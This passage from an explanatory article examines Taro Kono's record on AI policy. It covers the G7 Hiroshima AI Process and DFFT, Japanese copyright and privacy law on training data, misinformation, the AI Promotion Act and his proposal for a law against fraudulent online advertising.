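Accurate data would not solve the whole problem, because a language model can combine true material into a false statement. ChatGPT's mistake in calling Kono prime minister may not have come from a false document. People can also ask a model trained on accurate data to write fake news. Governments need other tools for these risks, such as testing the model itself or labeling AI-generated content. Freer data flows could even make privacy worse if the protections fail, because they give developers more personal data to work with.

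The new body was more modest than Kono had described. G7 ministers decided in December 2023 that it should sit within the OECD, and it existed there by the following March. The OECD now has a DFFT Expert Community, which helps turn the concept into practical policy, according to the OECD's *Data free flow with trust*. The G7 digital ministers restated their commitment to DFFT in May 2026. Kono deserves more credit for the new body than for anything the G7 agreed on AI, because he had canvassed the other governments about it and chaired the December talks.

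### Who led the Hiroshima AI Process?

The ministers' planned talks on generative AI soon followed. At their summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023, the G7 leaders told "relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and discuss generative AI by the end of the year. They repeated the Takasaki list of topics almost word for word in their communiqué.

According to a Japanese government summary, Matsumoto chaired a one-hour video meeting on 7 September. The ministers agreed at the meeting on an outline of principles for developers. On 30 October the leaders welcomed 11 finished principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the whole package, with an added set of principles for everyone involved with AI, including users.

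At the December meeting, Junji Suzuki, Matsumoto's successor as communications minister, chaired the discussion of the Hiroshima AI Process, and Kono chaired the discussion of DFFT, according to the Digital Agency's *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2023).

*G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a Yomiuri article carried by Asia News Network, credits Kishida with proposing the process. His adviser Hideki Murai coordinated the ministries. The article names the communications ministry, the economy ministry and the Cabinet Office among the bodies involved, but not the Digital Agency.

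Kono's known contribution is small by comparison and does not show that he shaped the principles or the code. He co-chaired the meeting that planned the talks, and his agency was one of three hosts in December. In March 2024 he attended a G7 meeting in Trento, Italy, where ministers agreed to promote the code and develop ways of monitoring its use. While there, he discussed the follow-up with Alessio Butti, an Italian government under-secretary, according to the Digital Agency's *Results of G7 Industry, Technology and Digital Ministerial Meeting* (2024). The ministers in Trento also agreed to produce a toolkit for AI in the public sector, which was much closer to his job.

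The code and the principles cover the same 11 points, which the G7 (2023) listed in full in the December statement. Developers should look for risks before they release a system, and for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose how they manage risk, and guard against hackers and insiders. Where technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content, for example with a watermark. They should also give priority to safety research and to problems such as climate change and health, and support technical standards. The last point, protecting personal data and intellectual property in the data they use, is closest to Kono's argument in Takasaki. The principles for everyone add a twelfth, to promote responsible use, partly by improving digital literacy.

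All of this is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty-five organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published reports by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that belongs to the process's community of partners. CAIDP welcomed the reports, but in June 2025 it told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and it asked for enforceable rules. Its criticism is fair, because a company with something to hide can choose not to report.

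Support has nevertheless spread well beyond the G7. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined a Friends Group that Japan launched in 2024. The communications ministry has also stayed involved, and sent Noriko Horiuchi, one of its state ministers, to the G7 digital meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026.

The day before that meeting, the OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting system for smaller firms and for companies that only deploy AI. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD has aligned it with other widely used risk-management approaches, and companies can cite tools they already use. That should save them some duplicate work, a modest, practical form of the interoperability that Japan had argued for in Takasaki.

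## How much regulation of AI did Kono favour?

In his June 2023 interview with Jiji Press, Kono said that Europe wanted to restrict the data used to train generative AI because of concerns about human rights and privacy. According to Arab News Japan, he said that Japan, the United States and Britain put AI development first and thought governments should set restrictions only when needed. He was describing national positions, including his own government's, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of what he personally wanted.

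On 26 May 2023, Kono told the government's outside advisers on AI that it was important to deal with risks such as disinformation, according to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議, 2023). But he said that a country that looked only at the risks would become needlessly timid about developing and using AI and would shut off its possibilities. He wanted the government to assess the risks and the possibilities with equal accuracy and then adopt balanced measures. He did not name any rule he wanted to add or drop.

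Both statements fit a light-touch approach, which relies on existing law and voluntary guidance and adds binding rules only where someone has shown a need for them. They leave open how strong the proof has to be. A government that waits until people are hurt and one that acts on a plausible forecast of harm could both say that they regulate only when needed.

His other remarks from that spring do not show how much regulation he favoured. According to the AI戦略会議 minutes, in a written statement to the council's first meeting on 11 May, after a trip to the United States, he listed concerns raised in Japan and abroad, including the spread of errors and bias, and harm to democracy. He did not propose a legal response to them. An archive's AI-generated summary of デジタル庁's *河野大臣記者会見(令和5年4月7日)* (2023), a press conference on 7 April, mentions that he commented on the General Data Protection Regulation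 (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and on Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but does not give enough detail to tell whether he approved of the ban.

Kishida drew the contrast between countries less sharply. He told the council on 11 May that no country was purely for promoting AI or purely for regulating it, and that each was looking for a balance to suit its circumstances.

### The case for a light touch

Kono's most frequently stated premise was that Japan is short of workers. He told Bloomberg that robots were no threat to a shrinking labour force, and a leaflet he issued in January 2026 lists self-driving cars, online medical care and other new technology among his answers to population decline. The government's advisers tied the shortage directly to AI policy. One said at a June 2025 meeting that American employers were already hiring fewer programmers because of generative AI, while Japan, which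 lacks workers, was the country best placed to benefit from it. AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) gives the advisers' remarks without their names.

This is a good reason to want AI widely used but a weaker reason to leave it unregulated, because an understaffed care home also needs to know that the software it buys is safe.

In his May 2023 statement, Kono also pointed to the speed of change and concluded that Japan had to respond appropriately and quickly, which could mean more rules or fewer. An adviser, rather than Kono, argued that lawmakers cannot decide in detail, case by case, what a changing technology should be allowed to do, and expected more laws that state principles and leave companies to judge the risks themselves. Another adviser complained in 2025 that amending the privacy law took enormous effort, and that the debate behind an amendment could be years old by the time it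 came into force. But slow lawmaking can also be a reason to start early. If an amendment takes three years, a government that waits for clear harm before drafting one leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

The advisers argued for relying on existing law, an argument that does not appear in Kono's statements on AI. One of them told the May 2023 meeting that the authorities should apply current law as strictly as possible and add as little to it as possible. This adviser thought strong regulation would hinder legitimate uses, while illegitimate ones would continue where the authorities could not easily see them. Others wanted the government to separate the problems that AI creates from older problems that recur in AI.

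One panel member, however, called the choice between binding law and voluntary guidance unproductive. The member said a well-designed law against grave risks to human rights, security or democracy could help companies by making clear what was required of them.

Kono had also pursued data rules that work across borders, before and during the G7 meeting in Takasaki. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, argued for a similar approach to AI itself. He wanted countries to analyse and verify it "under an international framework", according to The Japan Times (2023). Companies benefit when countries' rules are compatible, but compatible rules can still be strict.

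Some of Kono's party colleagues saw this consideration as a reason for more law. In March 2023, an LDP project team under Masaaki Taira, who later succeeded Kono as digital minister, drafted *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a white paper on AI strategy. The team wrote that Japan had relied on guidelines since 2019, with no binding law on AI in general and separate rules for fields such as medicine and transport. It warned that a wide gap between Japan's rules and those of other countries could isolate the Japanese AI market. It asked the government to study measures, including legal regulation, in three areas: serious violations of human rights, national security, and improper interference in democratic processes. Regulating "only when needed" could allow all of these measures if the government judged them necessary.

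### Training data and copyright

Japan settled much of the copyright question before ChatGPT existed. The Diet added Article 30-4 to the Copyright Act in 2018, on the view that deep learning does not normally harm rights holders. Taro Yamada, an LDP member of the House of Councillors, recounted this history when he questioned the government on 29 March 2023. Article 30-4 lets a developer copy works for data analysis without permission or payment, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the copying would not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests.

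An official of the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained that limit to Yamada, according to a record of the exchange on his website, taroyamada.jp (2024). It depends on whether the copying competes with the market for the work or blocks a market that the work might have in future, which the courts ultimately decide case by case. The official was definite that if someone sells a database for data analysis, a developer may not simply copy it to train an AI model.

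Under Article 30-4, a start-up that copied a million pages of manga from the web to train an image generator would probably not need a licence. But if a publisher was already selling those pages as a data set for analysis, the start-up would have to pay for it. If the generator produced a near copy of one page, the ordinary rules on infringement would apply to that picture.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive also allows commercial data mining, but it gives publishers more control by letting rights holders opt out. Britain allowed such copying without a licence only for non-commercial research, and in the United States its legality depended on how courts applied fair use. Japan was therefore more permissive on copyright than Britain, although Kono had grouped the two together.

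Creators objected that a company could take their work without asking, pay nothing, and sell a tool that competes with them. The limit in Article 30-4 does little to help an individual illustrator, who has to find out that a developer used their pictures and then go to court. According to taroyamada.jp, Kishida acknowledged in the Diet on 3 April 2023 that questions about AI and copyright remained unsettled. Yamada thought it risky to let court rulings steer policy, and called for a new copyright law for the digital age.

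Supporters of the law replied that it already balanced innovation against creators' rights. One adviser told the council in May 2023 that Japan led the world in several kinds of content, and that if Japanese developers held back out of consideration for creators, foreign companies would train on Japanese work and overtake them. This is a real danger, but Article 30-4 does not prevent it, because foreign developers can rely on the article too. An adviser made this point in 2025 but still called the freedom to train very important for AI.

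A payment scheme would address part of the creators' complaint without giving each of them a veto. In May 2023 an adviser suggested discussing the idea, though not adopting it immediately, and admitted that Japan's existing compensation schemes had problems. Disclosure would also help, because creators cannot enforce their rights without knowing what a model was trained on. The same adviser thought the government should work out whether developers had to reveal their training data, and in how much detail.

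Kono is not on record as taking a side between creators and developers. In the Jiji interview, he attributed Europe's position to human rights and privacy, without mentioning copyright. The education ministry was responsible for copyright policy.

### Training data and privacy

Kono's contrast is more accurate for privacy. Italy's data protection authority ordered the suspension of ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, published its demands on 12 April and lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI had made changes. It kept its investigation open, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary, *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*. DW's *EU* reports that the authority had told OpenAI to be more open about how it processed data, to get users' permission before using their data to develop the software further, and to control access by minors. On 13 April, Spain announced an investigation and European regulators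 set up a joint task force.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to process any personal data, even data from public websites. Japanese law was looser in 2023. A company generally had to specify what it would use personal information for, but it could collect ordinary details, such as a person's name and job, without consent. It needed consent, with some exceptions, to acquire sensitive information such as medical histories and criminal records.

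Japan already restricted training data when Kono gave his interview. Earlier that month, its privacy regulator had warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent. Britain's rules were also closer to the EU's than he suggested, since Britain had kept most of the GDPR after leaving.

Three years later the government backed a bill to loosen the Japanese rule by letting AI developers use medical and criminal records without each person's consent. Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, defended the bill by warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind, according to *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

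The practical argument for such a change is that a hospital cannot easily ask every former patient for consent, and the records of those who agree may not represent the rest. But patients gave their doctors this information for treatment, and someone with a rare disease can sometimes be identified even after their name is removed. It is also hard to remove a record from a model once a developer has trained the model on it. Matsumoto's warning explains why Japanese developers want the data but does not address these harms.

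Nothing on record shows what Kono thought of the bill. In 2023 he said that the government had to consider how to protect personal information and handle sensitive data. Someone who holds that view could support the bill if it had strong safeguards, or oppose it altogether.

### Misinformation

Jiji also asked Kono about people who use generative AI to spread falsehoods. He assumed that there would be regulations for them to break, answering, "If the spreaders try to break regulations, we’ll need to fight back using technologies."

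An adviser had suggested something similar in May 2023: software that estimates whether AI made an image or video, free for anyone to use. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had shown the need for it that month. The picture spread online, share prices dipped, and a major Indian television channel reported the explosion as real. But another adviser doubted that a duty to label AI-made content would work, because fakes are hard to detect and their makers might go underground. Detection software has the same weakness. It also cannot be used to check whether a claim is true, and people make plenty of false claims without AI.

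Takaichi, then a minister, told the same meeting she had heard that officials, companies and experts in Taiwan worked together to correct false news within two hours. That approach works whether or not AI produced the story.

Kono has also taken credit for ordinary policing. After the Kumamoto earthquake of 2016, someone falsely tweeted that a lion had escaped from the zoo. Kono oversaw the police at the time as chair of the National Public Safety Commission, and he recalls in his 2026 leaflet that they caught the culprit.

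### The AI Promotion Act and later policy

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act set up an AI headquarters in the cabinet and requires the government to write a basic plan, issue guidelines and investigate problems. It also directs government bodies to actively use AI. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalties for refusing.

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said he expected the state to use the powers if AI violated people's rights or interests. It would investigate and, where necessary, give the company guidance or advice. He wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and deploy AI.

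One adviser saw the new act's lack of penalties as a strength. The adviser said that officials with severe powers often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, whereas under the act both officials and companies could raise problems early without fear. That is plausible for a company that cares about its reputation or its relations with ministries. But a company that profits from the harm it causes can ignore advice, and the government would then need another law with penalties.

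The act is close to the approach Kono described in 2023, but there is no evidence that he shaped it. He had left the cabinet almost eight months earlier, and Minoru Kiuchi was the minister in charge.

By 2026 the government was reconsidering parts of the approach. On 10 July Takaichi, now prime minister, approved the draft of a second basic plan at a meeting of the AI headquarters. According to the minutes (人工知能戦略本部, 2026), she called for a thorough review of rules across the ministries on the assumption that people will use AI, which continues the effort to remove obstacles. She also wanted the state itself to be able to evaluate highly capable AI, and said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules and strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute for that purpose. She gave cyberattacks as an example of the new risks. Hisashi Matsumoto told the meeting that the government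 would use several AI models to check its important systems for weaknesses.

A review does not have to end in binding duties for developers. But the state cannot test a powerful model unless the developer provides access, and a voluntary arrangement works only as long as developers agree.

On 9 November 2026 Takaichi spoke online at a meeting on AI security hosted by France. She named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and said international cooperation was essential, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also said Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. But Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that she did not sign the closing document.

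### Did Kono speak about loss of control?

Kono is not known to have commented publicly on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The harms he named in 2023 were errors, bias, disinformation, privacy breaches and damage to democracy.

Kono could have said more in *Japan's Agenda for the New International Order* (2024), a long essay on security that he published in September 2024, while still digital minister. He recommended unmanned combat aircraft and large numbers of underwater drones armed with torpedoes. He also warned that as more countries acquired nuclear weapons, a computer error could be among the causes of a nuclear war. He did not mention AI in either connection, or at all in his *Georgetown University Commencement Speech* (2025), which was mostly about America's role in the world.

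This does not show what Kono thinks about loss of control. He may worry about it, dismiss it, or never have been asked about it in public.

### Binding rules against fraudulent advertising

Kono has been more specific about online advertising. In May 2023, when he was also responsible for consumer affairs, he reported on legal amendments against misleading internet advertisements, according to a summary of デジタル庁's *河野大臣記者会見(令和5年5月12日)* (2023).

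Three years later he called for faster action in a discussion with Ken Suzuki, co-founder of the news app SmartNews, scheduled for 26 April 2026 in the Tech for Impact Summit's programme for *Who Governs the Digital Public Square?*. Suzuki recommended Taiwan's approach, which requires platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours and holds the platforms liable. Kono proposed passing a law quickly so that enforcement could begin within a month, according to Washinmura's *Former Digital Minister Taro Kono Urges One-Month Enactment of Anti-Ad Fraud Legislation* (2026).

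That account is a machine-written summary of a press release and does not quote him. It is reasonable evidence that he wanted a binding law quickly, but not that he accepted every part of the Taiwanese model. The two men also debated whether social networks should check their users' identities, and how to reconcile such checks with Japan's creative culture.

Some of these advertisements use AI to imitate the faces and voices of celebrities. On 7 August 2026 seven ministries and agencies asked large platforms in writing to do more about the advertisements, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026). The platforms did not have to comply with the request, so Kono had asked for more here than the government was doing. His position is still compatible with restricting only when needed, because fraud has identifiable victims and,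 if Suzuki was right about Taiwan, another government had already tried a remedy that worked.
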